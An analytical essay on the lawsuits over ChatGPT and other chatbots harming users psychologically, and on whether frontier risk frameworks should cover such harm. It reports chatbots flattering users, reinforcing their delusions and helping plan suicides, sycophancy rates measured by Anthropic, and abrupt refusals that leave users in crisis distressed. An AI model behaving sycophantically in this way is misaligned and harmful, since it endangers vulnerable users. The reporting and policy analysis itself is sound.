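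Some of the states also want courts to restrict OpenAI's development of self-improving models unless it can show that they are aligned with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). Such an order would be close to a release gate. But the condition concerns self-improvement, so a model could satisfy it and still harm vulnerable users.

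Oregon followed on 17 November with a $2.035 billion suit in Multnomah County, according to *AG Rayfield Launches “Keeping Kids Safe” Initiative, Takes Action Against OpenAI* (Duncan, 2026). The state accuses OpenAI of falsely presenting ChatGPT as safe for children. It says the safeguards are easy to bypass even in the version for teenagers, which failed to alert parents when children asked about suicide or eating disorders.

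Oregon Attorney General Dan Rayfield said no particular incident in the state had prompted its lawsuit against OpenAI, and he cited cases from across the country, OPB reported in *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026). A family could not sue on that basis, but a state can bring a consumer protection case about what a company told the public. This makes state lawsuits better suited than family lawsuits to harm spread across many users. It also means Oregon might win without showing that ChatGPT injured any particular child, or how many children it injured.

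### Is a chatbot a product?

Under strict product liability, an injured person has to prove only that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, not that the manufacturer was careless. The rule developed for physical goods such as cars and bottles, and companies often argue that software is a service or that its output is expression.

California has two main tests for a defective design. Under the first, a product must be as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect, and the Raines rely on this test, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). The second weighs the design's dangers against its benefits, taking into account whether a safer design was feasible. The comparison with copyright blocking is relevant to the second test, but OpenAI could reply that blocking a song lyric does no harm, whereas abruptly ending a conversation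 might hurt someone in crisis.

Plaintiffs can also claim that a company failed to warn them. OpenAI might successfully defend GPT-4o's design and still lose because it did not warn users or parents about a danger it knew of.

In the Character.AI case, Judge Conway treated the app as a product for Garcia's complaints about its design, such as missing age checks and characters that posed as real people, but not for any complaints about the ideas the characters expressed. Her ruling does not bind the California courts, and no higher court will review it because the case settled.

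A 2023 California ruling on social media was less helpful to plaintiffs. In *Social Media Cases*, Judge Carolyn Kuhl of Los Angeles County Superior Court rejected the product liability claims but allowed the negligence claims. Her ruling does not bind the judge in the ChatGPT cases either. In March 2026, a jury in the same social media litigation found Meta and YouTube liable for harm caused by addictive features.

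The families suing OpenAI could therefore lose the argument about products and still win their cases. They would then have to prove that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care, so the evidence about rushed testing would become more important.

### Is a chatbot's output protected speech?

The First Amendment limits the power of American courts to punish speech, including through private lawsuits. In one precedent, *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two readers sued the publisher of *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* after they used the book to choose wild mushrooms and became seriously ill. A federal appeals court ruled that the ideas in a book were not a product and that the publisher had no duty to check them.

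OpenAI could argue that ChatGPT's replies are like the contents of that book. But the publisher had not written the book, and an encyclopedia does not store what a reader says about their troubles or change its text to suit the reader's beliefs. The court also distinguished books from aeronautical charts, which it thought were more like a compass, and a chatbot has something in common with both books and charts.

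Conway declined to rule at an early stage that Character.AI's output was speech, but she accepted that the company could invoke its users' right to receive speech. The free speech question she left unresolved has returned in the Florida State University case, where the widow argues that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

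Even a ruling that chatbot output is speech might not protect every reply. Massachusetts convicted Michelle Carter of involuntary manslaughter for pressing her boyfriend to kill himself, and in 2019 the state's highest court rejected her claim that the First Amendment protected her words. Carter knew that he was in immediate danger and wanted him to go through with it. Such knowledge or intention is much harder to attribute to a company whose software holds millions of conversations at once.

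Plaintiffs have good reason to focus on design. Limits on memory, session length or use by children are easier to separate from any particular idea than a rule requiring a chatbot to interrupt a suicidal conversation, which would affect what it says. Sycophancy is harder to classify because it is both a result of training and a pattern in what the chatbot says. A judge would have to decide whether a claim about excessive agreement is about the chatbot's design or the opinions it expresses.

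### Who is responsible for a suicide?

American courts traditionally treated suicide as a deliberate act that broke the causal link between earlier wrongdoing and the death, but they have made exceptions. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a California appeals court said that someone who negligently caused another person's mental condition could be liable for that person's suicide if the condition made the impulse irresistible. If the person could still have resisted, the defendant would usually not be liable for negligence.

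This creates a problem for families, because months of planning may suggest that the person was still making choices, even if the chatbot encouraged those choices throughout. The families can reply that a suicide should not excuse a company accused of failing to guard against it.

Establishing a duty of care is another obstacle. Psychiatric hospitals must take reasonable steps to protect their patients, but most people have no legal duty to prevent a suicide. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the Supreme Court of California ruled that pastors who had counselled a suicidal young man had no duty to refer him to a psychiatrist. OpenAI could compare ChatGPT with the pastors. The Raines could answer that they are suing over the sale of a dangerous product, and that ChatGPT, unlike the pastors, helped someone plan a death.

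In California, families must generally show that the chatbot was a substantial factor in the harm and that the harm would not have happened without it. They do not have to prove that it was the only cause. A previous illness does not defeat a claim if the chatbot made it worse, because defendants are responsible for the harm they cause even if a healthier person would not have been hurt. But the jury may conclude from the illness that the person would have become psychotic or died anyway.

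Social media companies and teenagers preparing for trials in California have disagreed about whether jurors should hear about alleged domestic violence in the teenagers' homes, according to Law360's *Social Media Cos., Teens Spar Over Evidence Ahead Of Trials*. Jurors may blame the technology too readily if they never hear about another possible cause, but they may overlook what the technology contributed if they hear about every family problem.

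Living plaintiffs such as Brooks and Works have an advantage because they can explain what they believed before they used ChatGPT and why they trusted it. They also avoid the special rules on suicide, but they still have to prove that the chatbot caused or worsened their delusions.

### What can a trial show that statistics cannot?

Population studies can estimate how many extra cases a chatbot causes without identifying which people they are. Suppose the chatbot increases the rate of an illness from r₀ to r₁. If the extra cases are spread evenly among users, the chance that it caused any one user's illness is

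(r₁ − r₀) ÷ r₁

Civil plaintiffs generally have to show a greater than 50% chance that their claim is true. A plaintiff who relied only on statistics would therefore have to show that the chatbot more than doubled the risk of the harm. Some American courts have used this doubling rule in cases about drugs and chemicals.

| Increase in risk | Chance that the chatbot caused one user's case |
|---|---|
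| 1% | 1% |
| 10% | 9% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 100% | 50% |
| 200% | 67% |

This can defeat valid claims when harm is diffuse. In the earlier example with 900 million users, a 2.2% increase in suicide would cause about 2,000 extra deaths a year. But those deaths would be among about 92,000 suicides, so the chance that the chatbot caused any particular one would be only about 2%. If every family relied on statistics alone, all of them would lose, including the 2,000 with valid claims.

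A trial can consider evidence about the individual that changes this estimate. Chat logs may show when a delusion first appeared, whether the chatbot introduced it, and what the person did after a particular reply. Relatives and doctors can describe the person's life outside the conversations. If someone had no earlier symptoms and began acting on a chatbot's instructions, a jury could reasonably find the chatbot responsible even if it barely changed the average user's risk.

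Chat logs can also be misleading. They preserve the chatbot's words in full but leave out many of the user's conversations with friends, sleepless nights and private thoughts. Jurors know the outcome, so earlier messages may look more ominous to them than they would have at the time.

A verdict about one death, even if correct, is almost no evidence of how common such deaths are. The lawsuits come from families who found the conversations, suspected the chatbot, and persuaded a lawyer that they could win, so the users in these cases are not a random sample. Ten verdicts against OpenAI would establish that its product can cause grave injury, but the total number of injuries might still be dozens or thousands.

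Lawsuits could also help with that question, because plaintiffs can demand internal documents and question employees under oath. They might learn how OpenAI calculated its weekly figures for psychosis and suicidal intent, how often its detectors were wrong, and whether staff saw a change after GPT-4o's release. Epidemiologists could use those records even if a jury rejected the claim. But companies often ask courts to keep such documents confidential, and a settlement can end a case before any come out at trial.

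## What did the companies change after they were sued?

OpenAI made its broadest promise about psychological harm before any of the families had sued it. On 2 May 2025, it published *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a post-mortem on the sycophantic GPT-4o update. In it, the company promised to treat problems of behaviour and personality as reasons to block a release, based on "proxy measurements or qualitative signals", even when trial users like the model. Under that rule, the few testers who thought the April update felt slightly off might have stopped it.

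On 4 August, OpenAI introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions and said it was gathering a group of experts on mental health and young people. The Raines sued on 26 August.

### OpenAI's measures and the dates of the suits

On the day of the suit, OpenAI said it was working on parental controls and exploring a way for teenagers to name an emergency contact. OpenAI released the controls at the end of September. Parents who link their account to a teenager's can get an alert when the system detects signs of acute distress. OpenAI also began moving sensitive conversations to models it considered safer, whichever model the user had chosen. In October it appointed eight outside specialists to an Expert Council on Well-Being and AI, which gives advice but does not decide on releases.

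On 27 October, OpenAI made the change that comes closest to widening a framework. It had long tested new models on suicide and self-harm, and it now added emotional reliance, as well as other mental health emergencies such as psychosis, to the standard tests for future releases. The tests then covered all four kinds of psychological injury except the slow loss of judgement.

Two more safeguards came in May 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes one, a feature that lets an adult user nominate another adult, who has a week to accept. If automated monitoring detects talk of self-harm that suggests serious danger, ChatGPT tells the user that it may alert the contact. A small team of trained reviewers then reviews the case, usually aiming to finish within an hour. If they share the concern, the contact gets a short message saying that self-harm came up, without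 any of the conversation.

The second safeguard looks for danger that builds up over time. A question about a medicine might be harmless on its own but alarming from someone who talked about dying the day before. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) explains that a separate model now writes "safety summaries", short notes about earlier warning signs. ChatGPT can use them in later conversations for a limited time, and only when there is a serious safety concern. The system covers suicide, self-harm and violence towards others, but not delusions that involve none of these.

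The table lists these measures with the main lawsuits and sorts the measures by the four meanings of "cover": research, measurement at each release, a condition for release, and public reporting.

| Date | Event | Kind of cover |
|---|---|---|
| 2 May 2025 | OpenAI says behaviour problems can block a release | Condition for release, with no stated threshold |
| 4 August 2025 | Break reminders; plan for an expert group | Reminders: none; expert group: research |
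| **26 August 2025** | **The Raines sue** | |
| September 2025 | Parental controls; routing to safer models | None |
| October 2025 | Expert council | Research |
| 27 October 2025 | New standard tests; estimates of users in distress | Measurement and public reporting |
| **6 November 2025** | **Seven more suits** | |
| **3 February 2026** | **A judge coordinates the California cases** | |
| 13 February 2026 | GPT-4o leaves ChatGPT | None |
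| March 2026 | Simulated users join the release tests | Measurement and public reporting |
| May 2026 | Trusted Contact; detection of risk over time | None, though OpenAI published some test results |
| **14 October 2026** | **Eight states sue** | |

About half of the measures change the product and may well protect people, but they are not "cover" in any of the four senses. OpenAI could have introduced them without changing how it decides whether a model is fit for release.

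### Did the lawsuits cause the changes?

The lawsuits may not have prompted these changes, despite the timing. Parents could get alerts five weeks after the Raines said in their suit that ChatGPT had discouraged their son from confiding in his family. But OpenAI announced its plan for parental controls on the day of the suit, so it had probably started on them earlier. It may have expected to be sued, or it may have been reacting to the deaths themselves, which would have given it a reason to act even without a lawsuit.

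Regulators were also pressing OpenAI. The FTC sent orders about companion chatbots in September 2025, and California enacted SB 243 in October. Any of these pressures could explain a new feature that autumn. The new release tests originated earlier, when OpenAI promised in May to test for sycophancy.

The timing of GPT-4o's withdrawal does not show that the lawsuits caused it. OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT ten days after a judge coordinated the cases, most of which concern that model, but it had announced the removal on 29 January, five days before the judge's order. OpenAI (2026) said it was withdrawing GPT-4o because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day and newer models now offered what those users liked about it. It did not mention safety or the lawsuits. OpenAI had also tried to withdraw GPT-4o in August 2025, but brought it back for paying subscribers after they protested,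 according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). That first attempt came before the Raines sued.

A company's stated reasons are weak evidence of why it made a change, because a defendant has to be careful about what it says. Plaintiffs in California generally cannot use a later safety improvement to prove negligence, but the state's supreme court allowed such evidence in a strict liability case, *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974). OpenAI therefore has a legal motive not to describe its removal of GPT-4o as fixing a defect. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) describes the company's new safeguards and its litigation under separate headings, and says the company will keep improving its technology "independent of any litigation".

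The lawsuits probably made OpenAI move faster, especially on protections for teenagers. The public record does not show more than that, although internal messages could if they come out at trial. The new safeguards did not prevent further suits. Almost everything in the table was in place by the time the eight states sued. Open Magazine's *When ChatGPT Becomes a Confidant* reports that Arizona is challenging both the chatbot's design and its marketing.

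### What was the head of preparedness hired to do?

In December 2025, OpenAI briefly looked as if it might bring mental health into its catastrophic-risk work. The company advertised for a head of preparedness at $555,000 a year, and Altman's post about the job named users' mental health alongside cybersecurity (Rogelberg, 2025). Altman wrote that the effect of models on mental health was something "we saw a preview of in 2025", according to Engadget's *OpenAI is hiring a new Head of Preparedness*.

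The formal job was narrower than Altman's post. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025) describes a listing for someone to run the Preparedness Framework, covering misuse, cybersecurity threats and other effects of more capable models. The framework had no category for mental health, so whoever took the job would have had to change it before using it to hold back a model on those grounds. The post is evidence that the chief executive saw mental health and catastrophic risk as related, but it did not change the framework.

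### Can a bad result stop a release?

OpenAI publishes its psychological test results in system cards, and several of them show a model doing worse than its predecessor. What OpenAI did after those results is the best available evidence on whether the tests constrain its decisions.

GPT-5.1 Instant came out on 12 November 2025, 16 days after OpenAI added the new tests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reports that the model did slightly worse than the October version of GPT-5 on both mental health and emotional reliance. The emotional reliance score fell from 0.986 to 0.945, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.1 API with improved coding capabilities and new developer features*, which means the failure rate roughly quadrupled, from 1.4% to 5.5%. Early trials with real users also suggested a decline on emotional reliance and a slight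 improvement on mental health, but OpenAI had little statistical confidence in either result. OpenAI released the model and said it would keep investigating.

That decision was defensible because the tests are deliberately hard and the August version of GPT-5 had done far worse. But this was also the kind of case the May 2025 promise was about, because a proxy measurement pointed to a problem in a model that OpenAI had made warmer and more conversational.

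GPT-5.3 Instant followed in March 2026. OpenAI tested this model with simulated users who respond to its messages, and counted the messages from the model that broke OpenAI's policies. The failure rates below come from the scores in OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026).

| Area | GPT-5.1 Instant | GPT-5.2 Instant | GPT-5.3 Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 16.8% | 0% | 1.5% |
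| Emotional reliance | 5.5% | 4.8% | 0.8% |
| Self-harm | 15.5% | 8.0% | 8.9% |

The model had become much better on emotional reliance and slightly worse on the other two. It also did worse on self-harm in the older test with fixed conversations. OpenAI released it after a trial with real users showed no increase in bad replies about self-harm. A rule against any drop in scores would have blocked this model despite its gain on emotional reliance, and because the scores are noisy, it would sometimes block models that were no worse. A workable rule would need a minimum score or a largest permitted decline, and OpenAI's card includes neither.

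A company that mainly compares each model with its immediate predecessor can accept a series of small declines in performance that add up to a large one. In the fixed self-harm test, GPT-5.5 Instant failed 12.2% of the time, against 11.6% for its predecessor, GPT-5.3 Instant. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) treats the two as comparable because the difference was not statistically significant. But GPT-5.2 Instant had failed only 6.4% of the time, so the failure rate nearly doubled over two releases, although it stayed below the 16.4% of GPT-5.1 Instant.

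The same card says OpenAI runs these tests to make sure that a model "meets our safety bar". There may therefore be a minimum, but the card does not state it, so an outsider cannot tell whether a failure rate of 20% or 50% would have stopped the release.

The rules for weapons and hacking work differently, though they don't necessarily stop a release either. GPT-5.5 Instant was the first Instant model that OpenAI treated as High in biology and cybersecurity, and the company released it with the safeguards that its Preparedness Framework requires at that level. Those rules are binding because OpenAI stated in advance which result would matter and what it would then have to do. It has made no such statement about psychological tests, which it reports separately. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) covers the simulated conversations about mental health in a chapter on health, next to a test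 of medical advice.

OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra makes it less convincing to argue that behaviour is too hard to measure for a strict rule. Once OpenAI had determined that the model might reach the Critical level for cyberattacks, it strengthened its safeguards. It introduced alignment tests that Astra models had to pass before staff could use them widely as coding agents, and paused work that did not meet the new safeguards. Alignment tests are also an imperfect measure of how a model tends to behave, but OpenAI made them binding because it thought the danger was serious enough.

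OpenAI therefore considers psychological test results in its decisions but is not bound by them. The company has said that these results can block a release, but it has published no score that would require it to act. It released GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.3 Instant after their tests had shown a decline.

### Character.AI, Meta, Anthropic and Google

Character.AI took the most drastic step. In November 2025, about a year after Garcia sued, it stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters, citing news reports and questions from regulators. The ban effectively withdraws the product from minors, which protects them without anyone having to agree on what a safe reply looks like. But no test result triggered the ban, it does not protect adults, and it depends on the company working out how old its users are.

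Meta's changes came after Reuters revealed in August 2025 that the company's internal guidelines had allowed its chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. Within weeks, Meta said it would train the chatbots not to discuss suicide, self-harm or eating disorders with teenagers, and in early 2026 it suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters. These are restrictions on use, like Character.AI's, and belong to none of the four kinds of cover.

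Anthropic comes closest to having a formal policy on these harms. In April 2025 it published a framework for harms below the catastrophic level, which lists physical, psychological, economic and societal harm, and harm to people's autonomy. The framework guides research, testing and rules on use, but unlike the Responsible Scaling Policy, it has no thresholds that trigger required protections. Anthropic has since added a detector that looks for signs of suicide risk in conversations with Claude and shows users where to get help.

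Anthropic has also measured sycophancy in real use and published unflattering results. In a passage quoted by the programmer and blogger Willison, it reports sycophantic behaviour in 38% of conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships, and describes these as exceptions among the subjects it studied. The high rates in these subjects are worrying because many delusions have religious themes and a sycophantic adviser can do a lot of damage to a marriage. This is research and public reporting, but the quoted passage includes no commitment by Anthropic to hold back a model.

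Google is the only one of the four companies to have put anything related in its catastrophic-risk framework. It added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025, before the Gavalas family sued over Gemini, and the threshold covers only deliberate misuse.

These comparisons make it less likely that lawsuits alone explain the changes. Anthropic made changes even though the families' suits described earlier do not name it, and Meta made changes after a news report. The comparison is imperfect, because every company could read about the Garcia case from October 2024 and imagine being sued next.

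### Do the safeguards work?

Most of the evidence comes from the companies. OpenAI says that its detection of risk over time raised the rate of safe replies in long conversations by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. It reports gains of 39% and 52%, respectively, for GPT-5.5 Instant when the warning signs were in separate conversations. OpenAI does not give the starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 60% safe replies to 90%, or from 20% to 30%.

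Progress is also uneven. In *GPT 5.5*, a review of the April 2026 model, Mowshowitz saw no improvement in its scores on mental health, emotional reliance or self-harm. The tests only check whether a reply broke OpenAI's policy, as Mowshowitz noted, so they can miss harm from a model that follows the policy.

There is little independent evidence about these changes. The audit by Weilnhammer and colleagues found newer chatbots generally safer than older ones from the same company, which supports OpenAI's account of its models. The parental controls have done less well. Soon after they appeared, the *Washington Post* columnist Geoffrey Fowler bypassed them in about five minutes by logging out and opening a new account. OpenAI later tried to estimate users' ages from their behaviour, which might catch some teenagers who do the same but will also mistake some adults for teenagers.

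Trusted Contact is hard to scale. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. If that rate holds among 900 million users, it amounts to 1.35 million people a week, or about 8,000 an hour. A small team could not review every case within an hour. The feature can work only if few users enrol or if the automated system sends reviewers a small fraction of the cases, and either way most people at risk will not benefit. The loneliest users may also have nobody to nominate.

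None of this evidence establishes whether fewer people have been injured. Scores and response times are easier to measure than prevented suicides, and the companies made the changes so close together that even if deaths had fallen, it would be hard to attribute the drop to any one change.

### What do the safeguards cost users?

As Morrin warned, a chatbot that suddenly refuses to continue may hurt the person it is meant to protect. Ni and Yang (2025), in *Even GPT Can Reject Me*, call this "abrupt refusal secondary harm". They describe a user who felt complete empathy from a chatbot until a safety warning cut the conversation off, leaving the user distressed and isolated. Their evidence is a comparison with therapy and a few accounts from users, which makes the harm plausible but doesn't establish how common or serious it is.

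Ni and Yang propose that the chatbot explain its limits before a crisis, acknowledge the user's distress, say plainly which rule applies, and offer at least two safe things to do next. Nobody has tested this. One of their sample lines ends by inviting the user to come back and "keep building on what's working for you." A chatbot that is so tactful about its limits might make people more attached to it, as the warmer versions did in the trial by Kirk and colleagues.

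OpenAI is under pressure to make its models both more and less cautious. When it announced that it was retiring GPT-4o, it promised to deal with "unnecessary refusals and overly cautious or preachy responses". Five weeks later, it presented GPT-5.3 Instant, the model whose self-harm scores slipped, as having fewer dead ends and caveats. The two may be unrelated, but a company that gets daily complaints about preachy answers, and hardly ever hears from someone whom a caveat helped, will be tempted to remove too many caveats.

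The safeguards also require people or software to read what users write in a crisis. With Trusted Contact, users at least choose whether to enrol, and the contact never sees the conversation. Safety summaries are more intrusive because they carry a record of a person's crisis from one conversation into the next. In OpenAI's own checks, the summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but only 4.34 for factual accuracy, so some presumably contain mistakes. A mistaken summary could make ChatGPT treat a novelist researching a death scene as a suicide risk for as long as the summary lasts. Some people may also stop mentioning suicidal thoughts if they know that doing so could set off an alert, and then neither ChatGPT nor anyone else could respond to them.

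Losing the model was also hard for some users. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that some users were building their own versions as GPT-4o's final removal approached in February 2026. A psychologist in the article attributed the difficulty of letting go to "feel-good hormones". OpenAI gave 15 days' notice. Only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o, but that would be 100,000 people if ChatGPT had even 100 million daily users, and those who had stayed with an old model for its warmth were probably more attached to it than most.

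Their distress is a real drawback of withdrawing a model, and also a sign of the emotional reliance that made the model worrying in the first place. OpenAI tried to ease it by building some of what these users missed into GPT-4o's successors, with settings for warmth and enthusiasm, but this may only have moved the attachment to a new model. OpenAI removed GPT-5.1, the first of those successors, from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, four months after its release. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, developers can still use GPT-4o in their own products, where ChatGPT's parental controls, alerts and break reminders do not apply.

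## Should the frameworks be widened, or should these harms have rules of their own?

A company can take psychological injury seriously without putting it in a catastrophic-risk framework. OpenAI tests for it before release but handles it separately from weapons and hacking. So people who agree that the danger is real can disagree about whether the same rules should apply to it.

### Why keep the frameworks narrow?

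The Frontier Model Forum argues that ordinary risk management may not be enough for some dangers. It lists four features that these dangers share:

1. The model adds risk beyond what similarly effective tools already allow.
2. The harm could be severe and large in scale.
3. There is a credible pathway to the harm, even if it is unlikely to happen.
4. The harm could be instantaneous or irreversible once something triggers it.

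OpenAI's criteria are similar, and psychological injury meets only some of them. The Forum explains the fourth feature by saying that such dangers usually give companies too little warning to react in time. If the first clear sign of a biological attack is a hospital full of patients, the company has to act on a forecast. If a chatbot is harming users psychologically, the company can find worrying conversations one week and change the model the next.

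The Forum adds that governments generally recognise the risks in the frameworks, while culture may affect how people see other AI risks. A nerve agent would alarm any government, but talking to an AI companion every night might seem unhealthy in one country and harmless in another. This is a good reason to leave emotional reliance out of an international standard, but a poor one to leave out suicide, which governments almost everywhere try to prevent.

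The Forum expects companies to add new dangers to its list. It suggests finding them by studying how people use released models, then checking each candidate against the four features. OpenAI's estimates of how many users show signs of psychosis or suicidal intent came from this kind of usage study.

The Forum also warns of "risk creep", in which several models each add too little risk to matter alone, but the total becomes significant. Chatbots could likewise all become steadily more flattering without any company finding a problem, if each company asks only whether its chatbot is much worse than its rivals'.

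### Would a wider framework spread attention too thin?

OpenAI says it set a high bar for severe harm so that the worst risks "receive attention commensurate with their magnitude". Protecting against those risks takes substantial resources. Constantin reports that the monitoring OpenAI introduced as Astra neared the Critical level adds about 20% in computing overhead. Senior staff also have limited time. If the Safety Advisory Group spent half its meetings discussing whether a chatbot was too affectionate, it might miss a flaw in a safeguard against biological weapons.

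Much of the work would fall to different people, since a psychiatrist who reviews conversations about delusions would not also check virology tests. But both kinds of work would compete for the committee's time and for the power to delay a release. One more category would probably not overwhelm the committee, but others might follow. Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, argue that AI safety research also neglects addiction and deskilling, the loss of abilities that people stop practising. Others would propose adding job losses or biased decisions.

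In *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, Fearnley and Habli (2025) think the meaning of "safety" has widened to include both milder harms and new kinds of harm. Psychologists call this gradual widening of ideas about harm "concept creep". "Bullying", for example, once meant repeated and deliberate aggression by a stronger child, and now includes single incidents and adults at work. Fearnley and Habli think the word "safety" will stop being useful if everything becomes a safety issue.

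Fearnley and Habli's history of "safety" complicates both sides of the argument about frameworks. They count severe psychological damage, such as trauma, among the harms safety engineers traditionally tried to prevent, and treat existential risk from AI as a more recent addition. Someone who objects to including psychosis because "safety" should keep its old meaning would therefore have to object even more strongly to including loss of control. Fearnley and Habli do not say whether the widening is good or bad overall.

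A wider framework can still have a firm limit. If it covers only death and grave injury, it can include suicide and psychosis without including every chatbot that makes someone sad or forgetful. This limit would exclude most emotional reliance and the slow loss of judgement, so people who worry mainly about those harms would gain little from a wider framework.

A narrow framework can also misdirect attention. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that decisions about scope determine which impacts an organisation emphasises and how it measures success. OpenAI checked the April 2025 update to GPT-4o for catastrophic risks but not for sycophancy. A sycophancy test would have taken very little time away from work on biological weapons.

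### Do visible harms need a different kind of rule?

If-then rules suit dangers that have not yet occurred. As the Frontier Model Forum explains, a company that sets its thresholds in advance can avoid paying for protection too early or adding it too late. But people in crisis already talk to chatbots, so a company could watch for harm and correct it, and courts could make it pay for the injuries it failed to prevent.

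That division does not match what OpenAI tracks. Criminals were already carrying out cyberattacks when the company wrote its framework, and its High threshold for hacking covers new models that would increase the volume of existing attacks. Each new chatbot likewise has effects that nobody has seen yet, even if earlier chatbots have hurt people, so a company could sensibly decide in advance what to do if the next one does much worse on a test of delusions.

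Liability is also slow and incomplete. Character.AI had barred under-18s from open-ended conversations before it settled with Megan Garcia. If a product causes a small rise in suicides and most of the affected families cannot prove their cases, the company will pay for only a fraction of the harm and have too little financial reason to prevent the rest.

Monitoring is a better alternative, though it works quickly only for faults as obvious as the one in the April update.

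### Why do crisis conversations continue?

*The other half of AI safety*, an essay from May 2026, asks why a chatbot blocks a request for help with a weapon but lets a conversation with someone in crisis continue. There is a good reason to treat the two differently. Refusing to explain how to make a nerve agent does little harm to an honest user, but ending a conversation with a suicidal person may leave them alone at the worst moment. This is why critics of abrupt refusals want chatbots to keep talking.

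OpenAI has also explained why it responds differently to threats against others and to self-harm. In *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI said it sent conversations with users who were planning to hurt others to a small team that could ban their accounts. If the team found an imminent threat of serious physical harm, the company might tell the police. It did not refer cases of self-harm to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. This is defensible, since people may stop confiding in a chatbot if they think it could lead to a police visit. OpenAI has since added parental alerts and Trusted Contact, which notify someone the user knows.

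These reasons justify responding differently during the conversation, but they do not explain why the two dangers affect a release differently. OpenAI could let a crisis conversation continue and still refuse to release a model that handles such conversations badly. The essay's question is more useful as a challenge to the release rules than as an argument for blocking more conversations.

*OpenAI public policy agenda* (OpenAI, 2026), which sets out proposals for governments, similarly lists "frontier model safety, security, and accountability" and "youth safety" as separate headings. Neither heading naturally covers a 40-year-old who becomes delusional after weeks of talking to a chatbot.

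### Adding psychological harm but not social harm

In *Risk of What?*, Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues (2025) make a more systematic case for inclusion. They are mostly from the University of York, where several work on the safety of engineered systems. In that field, a system is safe if the risk of harm it poses is acceptable. Harm has mainly meant damage to people's bodies, property or the environment, and they would add psychological harm.

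Fearnley and colleagues would exclude systemic harms, such as the erosion of democracy or the reinforcement of racial discrimination. These harms depend on politics, culture and economics as well as the AI system, and may take decades to appear. An engineer cannot find them by examining a model's output. They quote the journalist Reed Albergotti, who compares including such harms to asking the US workplace safety agency to prevent discrimination and help people who have lost their jobs.

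Psychological harm is easier to assess because it happens to an identifiable person, and clinicians already have ways to measure it. Laws covering social media also provide a precedent. Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 defines harm as "physical or psychological", and Australia passed a ban on social media accounts for under-16s in 2024, largely out of concern about mental health.

Fearnley and colleagues suggest bow-tie analysis. The engineer writes the unwanted event in the middle of a diagram, with its causes on the left and its consequences on the right, then adds measures that could block each path. Their example is a chatbot that produces abusive messages, but the method could also be used for delusions. The central event would be the chatbot endorsing a false belief. Training on users' approval would be one cause, and a sycophancy test before release could block that path. One consequence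 might be that the user stops taking medication, which an alert to a relative might prevent. The diagram helps the engineer notice missing safeguards, but it does not show how likely each path is.

Their broad definition of psychological harm includes passing frustration as well as mental illness, because they want to capture what users experience. To avoid calling every irritating chatbot unsafe, they ask whether the risk is acceptable, so most of the difficulty lies in deciding which risks are acceptable. One company might accept a thousand extra psychotic episodes in return for helping millions of people, while another might accept none.

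Fearnley and colleagues write about safety assessment in general, not about catastrophe. A company could accept their whole argument and carefully assess psychological harm for every product without changing its catastrophic-risk framework. They give good reasons for measuring the harm, but anyone who wants the framework to cover it still has to show that it belongs there.

### Does a tested rule bind a company better than a promise?

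The best practical reason to use the framework is that companies sometimes follow it even when doing so is against their interests. OpenAI paused work on Astra because of its hacking ability. But it released GPT-5.1 Instant even though the model scored lower on psychological tests and OpenAI had promised that behavioural problems could block a release. A stated threshold would at least have made clear whether the release broke a rule.

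Adding these harms to OpenAI's framework would also extend its disclosure and reporting rules to them. For major releases, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its testing, the results for each Tracked Category and its reasons for releasing the model. Employees can ask for a summary of the results and report suspected violations. These procedures would make it harder for a company to overlook a bad mental health score.

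But the company also writes the rules. In April 2025 it dropped its ban on releasing models above "medium risk" (Fortune, 2025) and abolished the Low and Medium ratings (Axios, *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks*, 2025). It now decides whether its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, which leaves more room for judgement.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group cannot stop a release by itself. The company's leadership appoints the group's members, can reject its advice and can decide without it. Only the board can reverse the leadership's decision. A threshold for psychological injury would therefore be a commitment that the chief executive both made and could interpret.

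California law might make such a commitment harder to ignore, because the state can penalise a large developer for breaking its own published framework. But OpenAI has chosen its Frontier Governance Framework to meet that law's requirements, so a threshold that appeared only in its Preparedness Framework might not be legally enforceable.

### Is chatbot psychosis evidence of failed alignment?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that campaigns against building superhuman AI, gives a different reason to care about these cases. Its August 2025 essay *AI-Induced Psychosis* calls the harm to users tragic, but MIRI discusses the cases because it sees them as evidence that companies cannot reliably control what their models try to do, not because of the harm itself.

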